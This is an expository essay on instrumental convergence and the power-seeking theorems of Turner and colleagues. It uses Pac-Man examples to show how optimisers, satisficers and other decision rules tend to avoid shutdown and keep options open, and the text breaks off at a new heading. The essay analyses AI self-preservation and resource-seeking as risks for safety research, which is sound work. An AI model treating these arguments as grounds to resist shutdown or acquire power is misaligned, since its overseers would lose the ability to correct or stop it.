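# Instrumental convergence under optimal, satisficing and other decision rules

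## Why many goals favour keeping options open, and where optimal choice came in

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to take the same intermediate steps. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final one. For example, an agent that computes digits of pi and an agent that makes paperclips have different final goals, but both benefit from continuing to run and from having more computers and energy. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goal may therefore still be able to predict part of its behaviour. AI safety researchers care about the claim because these steps include resisting shutdown and taking resources that humans need.

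In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted. He gave the example of a chess-playing robot in a talk he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Its designers give it no wish to survive, but an unplugged robot can't play chess. Allowing itself to be unplugged therefore scores very low by the robot's own standard, and a capable robot will act to prevent it. Omohundro expected the robot to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources for similar reasons.

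Nick Bostrom named the claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He defined an instrumental value as convergent if attaining it would raise the chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. The five he discussed were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, which people don't feel about filing a tax return even though it is a fairly convergent goal today. He also qualified his claims about individual values. For instance, software that can copy itself has less reason to protect any particular machine, and an agent that arrives after its rivals have secured all the resources may have nothing left to acquire.

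### Goals and decision rules

Bostrom's thesis makes one claim about the world and another about agents. The first is that staying active, or owning more computers, raises the chance of achieving most goals. The second is about what agents will do, and it doesn't follow from the first unless we specify how an agent uses its goal to choose. A decision rule specifies this. It is a procedure that takes an agent's options, and how good each one is for its goal, and produces a choice or a probability of choosing each option. Examples are "take the option that serves the goal best", "take the first option that is good enough", and "roll a die", which ignores the goal.

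An agent's decision rule can lead it to keep gathering resources even when its goal is modest. Bostrom gives an example in a footnote of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. If it maximises the probability of success, it can always use spare resources to check again that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check raises that probability by less than the one before, but unless some other action offers more, the agent keeps checking and keeps gathering resources to do so.

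Omohundro's reason for expecting maximisation in particular came from economics, where a utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. According to the expected utility theorem, as Omohundro presents it, an agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility can be exploited, losing resources and gaining nothing by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive around in circles and never end up better off. Omohundro thought that a self-improving system would look for such weaknesses in itself and repair them wherever the repair did not take too many resources, so that in the limit it would behave like the rational agent of economic theory.

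Bostrom was less sure about this pressure, at least for an agent's beliefs. An agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and saves the effort of fixing them. Optimal choice thus entered the argument as an ideal that very capable agents might approach, though how closely remained an open question.

### A game with three outcomes

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) opens with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, which shows what the decision rule contributes. Pac-Man stands at a junction. If he goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can eat either a cherry or an apple. The game has no other endings.

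There are three outcomes. Let A be the set containing only death, and let B be the set containing the cherry and the apple. Pac-Man can reach B only by staying alive, which here means keeping his options open for one more move.

Suppose the agent has a utility function that assigns 10 to one outcome, 5 to another and 0 to the third. Turner and Tadepalli set aside the game's usual scoring, so death can get the 10. That would be a strange goal, but the exercise is to count across all goals of this form. A utility function's orbit is the set of functions produced by assigning its numbers to the outcomes in every possible way. Three different numbers and three outcomes give an orbit with 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 members. An optimiser, which always picks the outcome with the highest utility, behaves as follows.

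| Death | Cherry | Apple | Optimiser picks | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | A |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | A |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | B |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | B |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | B |

The agent goes right in four of the six cases because the best outcome can lie on the right in two ways and on the left in only one. None of these utility functions includes survival as such, and the agent has no instinct for it.

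Turner and Tadepalli get the same result by swapping utilities, which is more useful than counting rows because it also works for games too large for a table. In the first row, death is best. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes the cherry best (third row), and swapping those of death and the apple makes the apple best (last row). The same swaps on the second row give two more goals, and all four are different. Every goal that sends the optimiser to its death therefore has two rearranged versions that keep it alive. This does not depend on the particular numbers. If the agent cares about only one outcome, with utilities 10, 0 and 0, the orbit shrinks to three members, and two of them favour B.

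So far Pac-Man has known exactly what he will get. More generally, an agent chooses among the outcome lotteries it can bring about, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A guaranteed outcome is the simplest case. Suppose Pac-Man could also toss a coin to decide between two fruits. If one has a utility of 10 and the other 0, the coin toss has an expected utility of 5. Such a lottery is never better than the better of the two fruits, so adding it to B makes no difference to an optimiser.

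The result changes a lot if going right offers only the coin toss. Going right is then worth the average of the two fruits. If death has utility 10, that average is 2.5 and Pac-Man goes left. If death has utility 5, the average is also 5, a tie, and if death has utility 0, the average is 7.5 and he goes right. Of the six ways to assign the utilities, two now favour going left, two favour going right and two are ties. With utilities of 10, 9 and 0, four of the six favour going left. Two fruits still lie on the right in this version, but Pac-Man can no longer choose between them, and the tendency to stay alive came from having that choice.

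### The theorem about optimal policies

Most tasks take more than one move. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021) presented the first general theorems about such tasks. Omohundro, Bostrom and others had expected highly intelligent systems to seek power, while critics such as Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker suspected them of projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner and colleagues asked what follows from the structure of a task alone, without any assumptions about instincts. They took optimal behaviour as "a reasonable formalization" of high intelligence.

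The setting is the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards). It has finite sets of states and actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. When γ is 0, only the next state's reward matters to the agent. When γ is 1, only the long-run average reward matters, so the rewards of states the agent merely passes through make no difference. A policy is optimal if no other policy does better when rewards are weighted in this way.

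Turner and colleagues fix the states and transitions but leave the reward function unspecified. The agent then chooses among whole futures. For each policy, they record how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of each state's discounted visits multiplied by its reward. These records play much the same role as the outcome lotteries in the small game.

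Power, on their account, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they take a probability distribution over reward functions and ask how well an optimal agent would do, on average, from a given state. Write $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ for the most discounted reward that an agent can collect from state $s$ under reward function $R$. Then

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

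The definition subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot control the reward for its current state. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Pac-Man gives a simple example of the formula. Let each state's reward be an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A dead Pac-Man collects the death reward for ever, so the bracket equals $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ times that reward. The fraction in front cancels this factor, leaving the average of one uniform draw, which is 1/2. A living Pac-Man who is one step from either fruit, and will stay at the one he chooses, collects the larger of two rewards for ever. After the same cancellation, his power is the average of the larger of two draws, which is 2/3. Being alive gives him more power because the larger of two draws is greater, on average, than a single draw.

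An action is power-seeking relative to another if it leads, on average, to states with more power. A state's power depends on which reward functions are averaged over. If the only reward function rewards the agent for being dead, the death state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore use orbits, as in the table. They say that a statement holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it is strictly true for at least as many versions as its reverse is. They apply the same test to distributions over reward functions.

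The proofs use a symmetry argument. Suppose the futures available to the agent after going right include a copy of those available after going left, so that swapping certain pairs of states turns each left-hand future into a right-hand one. If a reward function makes going left strictly better, then swapping the rewards of those same states makes going right strictly better. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so the versions that favour left can never outnumber those that favour right.

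They use this argument to show that keeping options open tends to be optimal, and tends to seek power, at every discount rate. But the argument requires a symmetry that covers every step of the futures being compared, which they admit is hard to satisfy. When the discount rate γ is 1, only the long-run patterns have to match, meaning the share of time the agent ends up spending in each state. If one set of these patterns contains a copy of another, and neither set shares states with the remaining patterns that matter, then for most reward functions an optimal agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller.

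The paper's best-known result concerns shutdown. If shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, and the agent could instead remain forever in at least two other states, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere other than shutdown. In the full game of Pac-Man, walking into the ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions keep thousands of long-run patterns within reach. Most reward functions on this game don't resemble its actual score, but optimal play still tends to avoid immediate death.

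The result concerns where the agent ends up, so it leaves some freedom in the route. A robot that could idle forever in the centre of a room probably won't, but it may well cross the centre on its way elsewhere. Optimal actions are also not always power-seeking. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one action leads straight to two final states, and another leads to a third final state and, by a detour, to the same two. With rewards drawn from a uniform distribution and γ at 1, the second action has the greater power, 3/4 against 2/3. But it is optimal only a third of the time, because the agent prefers the direct route whenever one of the first two states is best.

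### How much depends on optimality

Turner and colleagues acknowledge several assumptions. The agent sees the full state of its environment, whereas most real tasks hide part of it. The environment must contain the right symmetries, and irregular randomness in its transitions can break them. They count every member of an orbit equally, although designers do not pick reward functions at random. The agent also behaves optimally, though even superhuman learned policies rarely do so in complicated environments. They expected their main conclusions to generalise but had proved them only for optimal policies in finite environments.

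The last assumption enters twice, since the definition of power also averages over *optimal* play. An appendix to the paper shows how much this matters. An agent can go left, where it easily finds its way to either of two final states, or right, where there are three. On the right, only one action out of an astronomically large number leads to the first state, only one leads to the second, and all the others lead to the third. An optimal agent knows the two rare actions, so with uniform rewards its power is 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that has merely explored for a while will almost certainly not have found them. It can then count on only one final state on the right, for a value of 1/2, so it has more power on the left. The appendix compares this to a lottery, where some policy has the reader pick the winning ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that the reader has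 the power to win.

One might conclude from this that optimising is the problem, and that an agent with a less demanding decision rule would be safer. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner used the results about optimal policies to explain why he thought maximisation was a bad frame. An agent that maximises over outcomes considers everything it could bring about and grades it all by one criterion, and he thought that only a very small set of objectives would avoid catastrophe if pursued this way.

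The table gives some support to this hope. In its third and fourth rows, death has a middling utility of 5, and the optimiser rejects it because it can get 10 by surviving. An agent that did not insist on the best outcome might let the ghost catch it and settle for the 5. Satisficers, which accept any option that reaches a threshold, and quantilizers, which draw at random from the better part of their options, both relax the requirement to choose the best.

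A year after the NeurIPS paper, Turner and Tadepalli reached the less reassuring conclusion that "optimality is not required". Their swapping argument requires only that rearranging the goal changes the choice from A to B, and a decision rule can meet that condition without maximising.

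## How to test a decision rule for the tendency

We can turn the swapping argument into a test for any decision rule we can write down. The steps below follow the conditions in Turner and Tadepalli's proofs.

1. List the options that the agent knows how to bring about. Each option is an outcome lottery. Call the whole list C.
2. Split the list. A holds what the agent can reach without keeping its options open, and B holds what it can reach only by keeping them open.
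3. Check that B contains n copies of A, for some whole number n.
4. Write the rule as p(X | u), the probability that an agent with utility function u chooses an option from the set X.
5. Relabel the outcomes, in the goal and in the options at the same time, and check that the matching probability stays the same or goes up.

A goal favours B if it makes the agent more likely to choose from B than from A. If a rule passes the test, at least n times as many goals favour B as favour A in every orbit.

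### Relabelling and copies

A relabelling, written φ, is a permutation of the outcomes. It rearranges the utilities in a goal and the probabilities in an option. Suppose φ swaps death and the cherry in the Pac-Man game. With utilities listed in the order death, cherry, apple, the goal (10, 5, 0) becomes (5, 10, 0), and the option "death for certain" becomes "the cherry for certain".

B contains n copies of A when each of n relabellings φ₁, …, φₙ turns A into a part of B, with φᵢ producing the part Bᵢ. Each relabelling must consist only of swaps, so that applying it twice puts everything back, and φᵢ must leave every part except Bᵢ unchanged. In Pac-Man, swapping death with either fruit turns A into the set containing only that fruit and leaves the other fruit unchanged, so B contains two copies of A. If A held two certain outcomes and B held five, B would contain two copies of A with one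 outcome left over.

Taken literally, this definition lets every set contain any number of copies of itself, because a relabelling may leave everything unchanged. Turner and Tadepalli point this out and allow it because it does no harm, since a set always ties with itself and the results don't count ties.

Step 5 requires two inequalities for every goal u:

$$p(A\mid u)\le p(B_i\mid \varphi_i u)\qquad\text{and}\qquad p(B_j\mid u)\le p(B_j\mid \varphi_i u)\ \text{ for } j\neq i.$$

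The left inequality requires that if the cherry is given death's utility, the agent is at least as likely to choose the cherry as it previously was to choose death. The right inequality requires that swapping the utilities of death and the cherry does not make the agent less likely to choose the apple.

### Retargetability and the counting proof

A rule is simply retargetable from A to B if there is a single relabelling φ such that, whenever the rule favours A under a goal u, it favours B under φu. An optimiser in the Pac-Man game is simply retargetable from death to the fruits, with φ swapping death and the cherry. It is not simply retargetable from the fruits to death, because a relabelling can send only one of the two fruits' utilities to death, so no single relabelling works for every goal under which the optimiser favours a fruit.

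Simple retargetability guarantees only that the goals favouring B are at least as numerous as those favouring A. To get a ratio of n to 1, Turner and Tadepalli define multiple retargetability, which requires n relabellings φ₁, …, φₙ for each orbit. For every goal u in the orbit that favours A:

- each relabelled goal φᵢu favours B;
- each relabelled goal belongs to the set of goals under consideration;
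- different relabellings never lead to the same goal, so φᵢu ≠ φⱼv whenever i ≠ j and both u and v favour A.

Their Theorem 3.6 shows that if a rule is retargetable from A to B in this sense, then in every orbit at least n times as many goals favour B as favour A.

The proof is a count. Let O_A be the set of goals in an orbit that favour A, and O_B the set that favour B. Apply φ₁ to everything in O_A. Every resulting goal lies in O_B, and there are as many of them as before, because a permutation never merges two different goals into one. Doing the same with φ₂ gives another set of the same size inside O_B, and this set doesn't overlap with the first. After n relabellings, O_B contains n separate sets, each as large as O_A. In symbols,

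$$|O_B|\;\ge\;|\varphi_1O_A\cup\dots\cup\varphi_nO_A|\;=\;|\varphi_1O_A|+\dots+|\varphi_nO_A|\;=\;n\,|O_A|.$$

The agent is therefore at least as likely to choose from B as from A for at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit. This fraction is 2/3 with two copies and 99/100 with 99 copies.

The ratio depends on the ban on overlaps. Suppose that Pac-Man dies under the goals (10, 5, 0), (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10), and eats a fruit under the other three. Swapping death with either fruit saves him in every fatal case. The orbit still splits three to three, not 2 to 1, because the two swaps turn the three fatal goals into only three different goals instead of six. Turner and Tadepalli tabulate a function with the same defect to show that they can't drop the condition.

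The theorem also depends on which goals are under consideration. If Pac-Man's designers would only give him goals that rank death first, every swap produces a goal they would never use, so the theorem doesn't apply. Goals that give every outcome the same utility cause a different problem, because relabelling leaves them unchanged. If an agent with such a goal chooses A, no relabelling will move it to B.

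The theorem doesn't require the goal to be a utility function. Turner and Tadepalli describe an agent whose only setting is a number from 1 to 6. It goes left if the number is 1 and right otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers sends it right, so the ratio is 5 to 1 even though only two fruits lie on the right. The ratio here comes from the number of settings, which doesn't have to match the number of outcomes.

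### Why passing the test is enough

We still have to show that the inequalities of step 5 make a rule retargetable. Suppose that u favours A. Then for each i,

$$p(B\mid\varphi_iu)\ge p(B_i\mid\varphi_iu)\ge p(A\mid u)>p(B\mid u)\ge p(B_i\mid u)\ge p(A\mid\varphi_iu).$$

The first inequality holds because an agent is at least as likely to choose from B as from any part of B. The next follows from step 5. The strict inequality is the assumption that u favours A. The last follows from applying step 5 to the goal φᵢu, which φᵢ turns back into u. Together, the inequalities show that the relabelled goal favours B.

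To rule out overlaps, suppose that φᵢu = φⱼv for two goals that both favour A, with i ≠ j. Then

$$p(A\mid v)\le p(B_j\mid\varphi_jv)=p(B_j\mid\varphi_iu)\le p(B_j\mid u)\le p(B\mid u)<p(A\mid u).$$

So the agent is less likely to choose from A under v than under u. But the same argument with u and v exchanged gives the opposite result, which is a contradiction. This step uses the requirement that a swap involving one copy leaves the others unchanged.

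Both inequalities have to hold for *every* goal, but for a large class of rules we don't have to check any goals.

### Rules based on expected utility

A rule is expected-utility-based if its choice probabilities depend only on the options' expected utilities. Expected utility is a sum over outcomes, so relabeling the outcomes in both the option and the goal only reorders the terms. For example, if death has utility 10, the option "death for certain" has expected utility 10. If we swap death and the cherry in both the option and the goal, the option becomes "the cherry for certain", and its expected utility is still 10.

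If the relabelling also leaves the whole list C unchanged, the agent faces exactly the same set of expected utilities as before, attached to different options. An agent that looks only at those numbers must choose the relabelled options with the same probabilities:

$$p(\varphi X\mid\varphi u)=p(X\mid u).$$

Both inequalities of step 5 then hold as equalities. This gives Theorem A.13 of Turner and Tadepalli: if B contains n copies of A, by relabellings that leave C unchanged, then under any expected-utility-based rule at least n times as many goals in each orbit favour B as favour A. The theorem covers satisficers that pick evenly among acceptable options, Boltzmann-rational agents (which are more likely to choose options with higher expected utility), and quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution. It also covers unusual rules, such as choosing the option whose expected utility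 is closest to a randomly drawn number.

A rule based on expected utility could still avoid the tendency, because of the condition on C. Suppose we give Pac-Man a fourth option, a fair coin toss between the two fruits, and use the utilities 10, 6 and 0.

| Utility of death | Expected utilities of the two fruits and the coin toss |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6, 3, 0 |
| 6 | 10, 5, 0 |
| 0 | 10, 8, 6 |

In each row, the expected utilities of the three options on the right are evenly spaced, because the coin toss is worth the average of the two fruits. An agent could find the three evenly spaced expected utilities and choose the remaining option. This agent would use only expected utilities, and it would choose death under all six goals.

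The theorem doesn't cover this agent because the list of options isn't symmetric. Swapping death and the cherry would turn the coin toss between the fruits into a coin toss between death and the apple, which isn't one of Pac-Man's options. An agent can use this asymmetry to work out which option is death. I doubt that anyone would build such an agent, and an optimiser with the same four options still goes right under four goals out of six. But the theorem does assume that the option list is symmetric, separately from what it assumes about the decision rule.

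### Mixtures of rules

Mixing two rules that pass the test gives a rule that also passes, so mixing them does not remove the tendency. Suppose an agent tosses a coin and behaves as an optimiser on heads and as a satisficer on tails. Relabelling leaves the choice probabilities of both rules unchanged, so it leaves their average unchanged too. Turner and Tadepalli prove that this holds for any combination in which raising one of the component probabilities never lowers the result, such as multiplying two rules' probabilities together and adding those of a third.

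Each rule in the mixture has to pass step 5, and it isn't enough for each to favour B under most goals. For example, suppose the orbit has six goals, numbered 1 to 6. One rule chooses A for certain under goals 1 and 2, and chooses B with probability 0.51 under the rest. Another chooses A for certain under goals 3 and 4, and chooses B with probability 0.51 under the rest. Each rule favours B under four of the six goals. But an agent that uses each rule half the time chooses A with probability 0.745 under goals 1 to 4 and 0.49 under goals 5 and 6, so the mixture favours A under four of the six.

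Averaging over goals works the same way as averaging over rules. If designers are unsure which utility function an agent will end up with, we can replace u with a probability distribution over utility functions and relabel the whole distribution. The average choice probabilities still satisfy step 5. Turner and Tadepalli use this to extend most of their results from single goals to distributions over goals.

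### Running the test on particular rules

The Pac-Man game is small enough to work out what each rule does under all six goals. The table gives the probability that Pac-Man chooses death, which depends on whether death has the highest, middle or lowest utility. Each of these three columns covers two of the six goals.

| Rule | Death best | Death middle | Death worst | Average | Goals favouring B and A |
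|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 4 and 2 |
| Minimiser | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 4 and 2 |
| Uniform draw of an outcome | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6 and 0 |
| Best of 2 draws | 5/9 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 4 and 2 |
| Always A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 6 |

A **minimiser** chooses the outcome with the lowest utility, yet it stays alive under four goals out of six. This follows from the result for optimisers, because minimising u is the same as maximising −u. But it still rules out explaining the tendency by saying that staying alive helps the agent get what its utility function rewards.

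**Uniform draw.** An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random and then achieves it survives with probability 2/3, whatever its goal. No goals favour A, so the agent passes trivially. The agent draws an outcome rather than an action. Pressing buttons at random in the full game would probably get Pac-Man killed early.

**Best-of-k sampling.** This agent draws k options at random, with repeats allowed, and takes the best one. With k = 1 this is the uniform draw, and as k grows it approaches the optimiser. With k = 2, the agent misses the best outcome only if both draws miss it, which has probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so it chooses the best outcome with probability 5/9. It chooses the worst outcome only if both draws select that outcome, which has probability 1/9, and it chooses the middle one with the remaining probability of 3/9. With k = 2, Pac-Man is therefore more likely to die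 than to live only when death is the best outcome.

**Always A** goes left whatever its goal is. Assigning death's utility to the cherry doesn't make the agent choose the cherry, so it fails step 5. It also isn't retargetable, since no relabelling of any goal makes it go right.

The uniform draw and the always-A rule both ignore the goal completely, but only the uniform draw shows the tendency, so ignoring the goal does not by itself prevent it. The always-A rule avoids the tendency because it treats death differently from the fruits for a reason unrelated to their utilities.

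### Why the average is always the same

Every rule in the table that passes the test has an average of 1/3. This pattern holds much more widely, and I think it best explains why the theorems cover so many rules.

Suppose that there are N options, each of them a certain outcome, that the rule ignores labels, and that the agent always chooses something. Fix a utility function u and average the probability of choosing an outcome o over all N! permutations of u:

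$$\bar p(o)=\frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\varphi}p(o\mid\varphi u).$$

If some of the utilities are equal, several permutations give the same goal, but each goal in the orbit comes from the same number of permutations, so the average over permutations is still the average over the orbit. Take any other outcome o′, and let ψ swap o and o′. Since the rule ignores labels, p(o′ | φu) = p(o | ψφu). As φ runs through all the permutations, so does ψφ. The averages for o and o′ therefore add up the same numbers and are equal. The N averages add up to 1, so each is 1/N.

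B's average share is therefore the number of outcomes in B divided by N. In the three-outcome game it is 2/3 for every rule that ignores labels. The rule can change only how that average is spread over the goals. An optimiser puts all of the risk of death on the two goals that rank death first, a minimiser puts it all on the two that rank death last, and a uniform draw spreads it evenly. Making an agent less of an optimiser moves the risk from some goals to others without changing the total.

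The same reasoning proves the 2 to 1 ratio in Pac-Man when the three utilities differ. The agent chooses its best, middle and worst outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1, so at most one of these probabilities can be greater than 1/2. Death can therefore be more likely than survival in at most one column of the table, which covers two of the six goals.

For larger option sets, the average can be more informative than the number of copies. If A has two certain outcomes and B has five, the theorem guarantees only a 2 to 1 ratio in favour of B, or 2/3 of the goals that aren't tied. But when all seven utilities differ, each outcome is best in exactly 1/7 of the orbit, so an optimiser chooses from B under 5/7 of the goals. Outcomes left over after counting copies can raise the true figure above the theorem's lower bound.

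For rules that depend on labels, averaging over goals and counting goals can give different answers about which side is ahead. Suppose an agent goes left with probability 0.4 whatever its goal, and otherwise optimises. Under the two goals that rank death best, it dies for certain. Under the other four, it dies with probability 0.4, so survival is more likely. Four of the six goals therefore favour B, as they do for a pure optimiser, but the average probability of death is (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.4)/6 = 0.6.

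This agent fails step 5 because it chose death with probability 1 when death had utility 10, but chooses the cherry with probability only 0.6 when we give that utility to the cherry instead. It still satisfies the definition of multiple retargetability directly, since each swap changes which side is more likely. Failing the five-step test therefore doesn't prove that the tendency is absent. "Most goals favour staying alive" is a weaker statement than "the agent will probably stay alive", even when we weight every goal in the orbit equally. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* discusses whether we can learn anything from such counts about the AI systems people will actually build, for the case of existential risk.

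### Counting options without checking for copies

Step 3 can be shortened to "check that B is bigger than A" when every option is a certain outcome, because any certain outcome can take the place of any other. With lotteries, this shorter check can give a badly wrong answer.

Turner gave a small counterexample. A contains one certain outcome, say death. B contains two lotteries. One gives the cherry with probability 0.3 and the apple with probability 0.7, and the other swaps these probabilities. B has twice as many options as A but contains no copy of A, because a relabelling can move a probability of 1 from death to a fruit but can't split it into 0.3 and 0.7.

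For an optimiser with utilities of 10, 9 and 0, the best option in B is always the lottery that gives the better fruit with probability 0.7.

| Utility of death | Utilities of the fruits | Best lottery in B | Optimiser picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 and 0 | 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 | A |
| 9 | 10 and 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | A |
| 0 | 10 and 9 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7 | B |

Each row stands for two goals, because either fruit can be the better one. The optimiser therefore picks A under four of the six goals, although B has more members.

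With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the middle row changes. Death is then worth 5 and the best lottery is still worth 7, so four of the six goals favour B. Which option most goals favour depends on whether the middle utility is above or below 7. An orbit tendency has to hold in every orbit, so there is none here. A minimiser has no orbit tendency either, because it picks B under four goals when the utilities are 10, 9 and 0, but A under four goals when they are 10, 1 and 0.

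The options can also be lotteries, provided their probabilities match and they share no outcomes. Suppose going left gives death with probability 0.7 and an injury with probability 0.3. Going right offers two lotteries with the same probabilities, one giving a cherry (0.7) or an apple (0.3) and the other a pear (0.7) or a plum (0.3). Swapping death with the cherry and the injury with the apple turns the left-hand lottery into the first lottery on the right and leaves the second unchanged. A similar pair of swaps produces the second. B therefore contains two copies of A again, and the theorem applies.

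### What goes on the list

So far we have taken the list of options as given. In practice, we have to make choices when we draw up the list in step 1, and those choices can determine the result before we look at the decision rule.

We have to choose what counts as an outcome. Consider an agent that watches a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", meaning nothing it does afterwards affects the image. Let an outcome be the full sequence of images the agent sees. Dying then leads to only one outcome, which makes up the set A. If the agent flips the second pixel instead, it has 49 moves left with 10,000 choices each, which lead to 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ different outcomes. These make up the set B. B contains that many copies of A, so almost every goal in every orbit favours survival or is tied.

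The ratio can be large even if the agent survives. If the bad first move leaves it able to flip only two pixels from then on, it still has 2⁴⁹ possible futures, about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, but the other move leaves room for more than 10¹⁸¹ copies of them.

Now suppose that an outcome also records the agent's own actions. A dead agent can still press its useless buttons in 10¹⁹⁶ different orders, and each order now counts as a separate outcome. Both first moves then lead to equally many outcomes, so the tendency disappears for optimisers. The only change is in the kind of goal we allow the agent to have. Optimisers tend to keep control of the image when their goals are about what happens in it, but not when their goals are arbitrary ones about which buttons to press.

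A real planner considers only some of the options open to it, so we also have to leave out those it doesn't know how to bring about. If it applies an expected-utility-based rule to the options it knows, we run the test on those options alone. Suppose that Pac-Man knows the way to the ghost and to the cherry but has never found the apple. The part of B that he knows contains one copy of A instead of two. There are six ways to assign three different utilities to death, the cherry and the apple, each giving a different goal, and death has a higher utility than the cherry under three of them. An optimiser that doesn't know the way to the apple therefore has no tendency to survive. Once it learns the way, it again survives under four of the six goals and dies under two.

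That calculation assumes that Pac-Man knows the same options whatever his goal is. Many planners search more carefully where they expect to find something valuable, so their goal affects which options they discover. p(X | u) then has to cover both the search and the final choice. If making the apple valuable leads Pac-Man to look for it, and he finds it as easily as he would have found the ghost, the rule can still pass step 5. But if the apple is so well hidden that he never finds it at any utility, giving it death's utility won't make him choose it, so the apple doesn't provide a second copy.

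## Threshold rules: agents that accept what is good enough

In the Pac-Man game, an agent that needs a utility of only 3 may settle for a death worth 5 even when one of the fruits is worth 10. The economist Herbert Simon called this "satisficing", a blend of "satisfying" and "sufficing", and thought it described people and animals better than maximisation does. In *Rational choice and the structure of the environment* (1956), he described a simple organism whose only need is food. It wanders until it sees some, then goes there and eats. It survives without comparing all the food in its surroundings, as long as it finds enough.

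Later definitions often keep Simon's threshold but leave out his organism's wandering. The online forum LessWrong, for example, defines a satisficer as an agent that aims for a set level of utility instead of the maximum. This definition doesn't specify which option the agent picks when several reach that level. An optimiser rarely faces an exact tie for first place, but a satisficer with a low threshold faces a tie in almost every decision, so we can't predict its behaviour until we know its tie-break, meaning how it picks among acceptable options. Simon's organism breaks ties by eating the first food it sees.

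### A uniform draw among acceptable options

Turner and Tadepalli use a different tie-break. Their satisficer collects every option whose expected utility is at least t and draws one of them at random, with equal chances. Its probability of choosing from a set X is therefore

$$p_t(X\mid u)=\frac{\text{number of options in }X\text{ with expected utility at least }t}{\text{number of options in }C\text{ with expected utility at least }t}.$$

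This rule passes the test because it depends only on the options' expected utilities.

The table shows how the threshold changes the result when the utilities are 10, 5 and 0. Each of the three middle columns gives the probability of death for two of the six goals.

| Threshold t | Death has 10 | Death has 5 | Death has 0 | Goals favouring B | Goals favouring A | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
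| 0 or below | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0, up to 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Above 5, up to 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

At t = 0 every outcome is acceptable, so the agent ignores its goal and survives with probability 2/3. At t = 7 only the best outcome is acceptable, so the agent behaves like an optimiser. At t = 3 two outcomes are always acceptable. Death is one of them under four of the six goals, and these goals are ties because the agent is equally likely to die or to eat a fruit.

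Turner and Tadepalli print the case of t = 3 next to the results for three other rules. They claim in the caption that two-thirds of the goals strictly favour B under all four rules, but in their own figures for the satisficer, only two of the six do. The theorem still holds because it ignores ties. Two goals strictly favour B and none strictly favour the alternative, so B has at least twice as many.

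The average probability of death is 1/3 in every row, as it is for any rule that ignores labels and always makes a choice. Lowering the threshold from 7 to 3 sometimes makes Pac-Man survive when death is the outcome he values most, and sometimes makes him die when he could have had a fruit worth 10.

With more options, a modest threshold makes the tendency to survive look stronger. Suppose there are 100 certain outcomes with different utilities, only one of which is death, and the threshold admits the best 50. Death is acceptable under half of the goals, and under those the agent picks it one time in 50. The agent is therefore more likely to survive than die under every goal, and its average probability of death is 1/100. An optimiser with the same outcomes has the same average, but it dies for certain under 1/100 of the goals and survives under the rest.

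The definition doesn't specify what the agent does when no option reaches the threshold, for example at t = 12. Turner and Tadepalli set every probability to 0, which works for the theorem, but a real agent has to do something. If it lowers the threshold in small steps until an option qualifies, the best option qualifies first, so the agent is an optimiser whenever its threshold is too high for any option to reach. If it stands still instead and the ghost catches it, it dies under all six goals.

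The result also depends on what counts as one option. Turner and Tadepalli's agent draws among outcome lotteries, so three routes to the same ghost count once. An agent that draws among routes would count them three times. At t = 3, with one route to each fruit, it would then die with probability 3/4 whenever death is acceptable, and four of the six goals would favour A. Extra routes make no difference to an optimiser with a single best outcome.

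### Stopping at the first acceptable option

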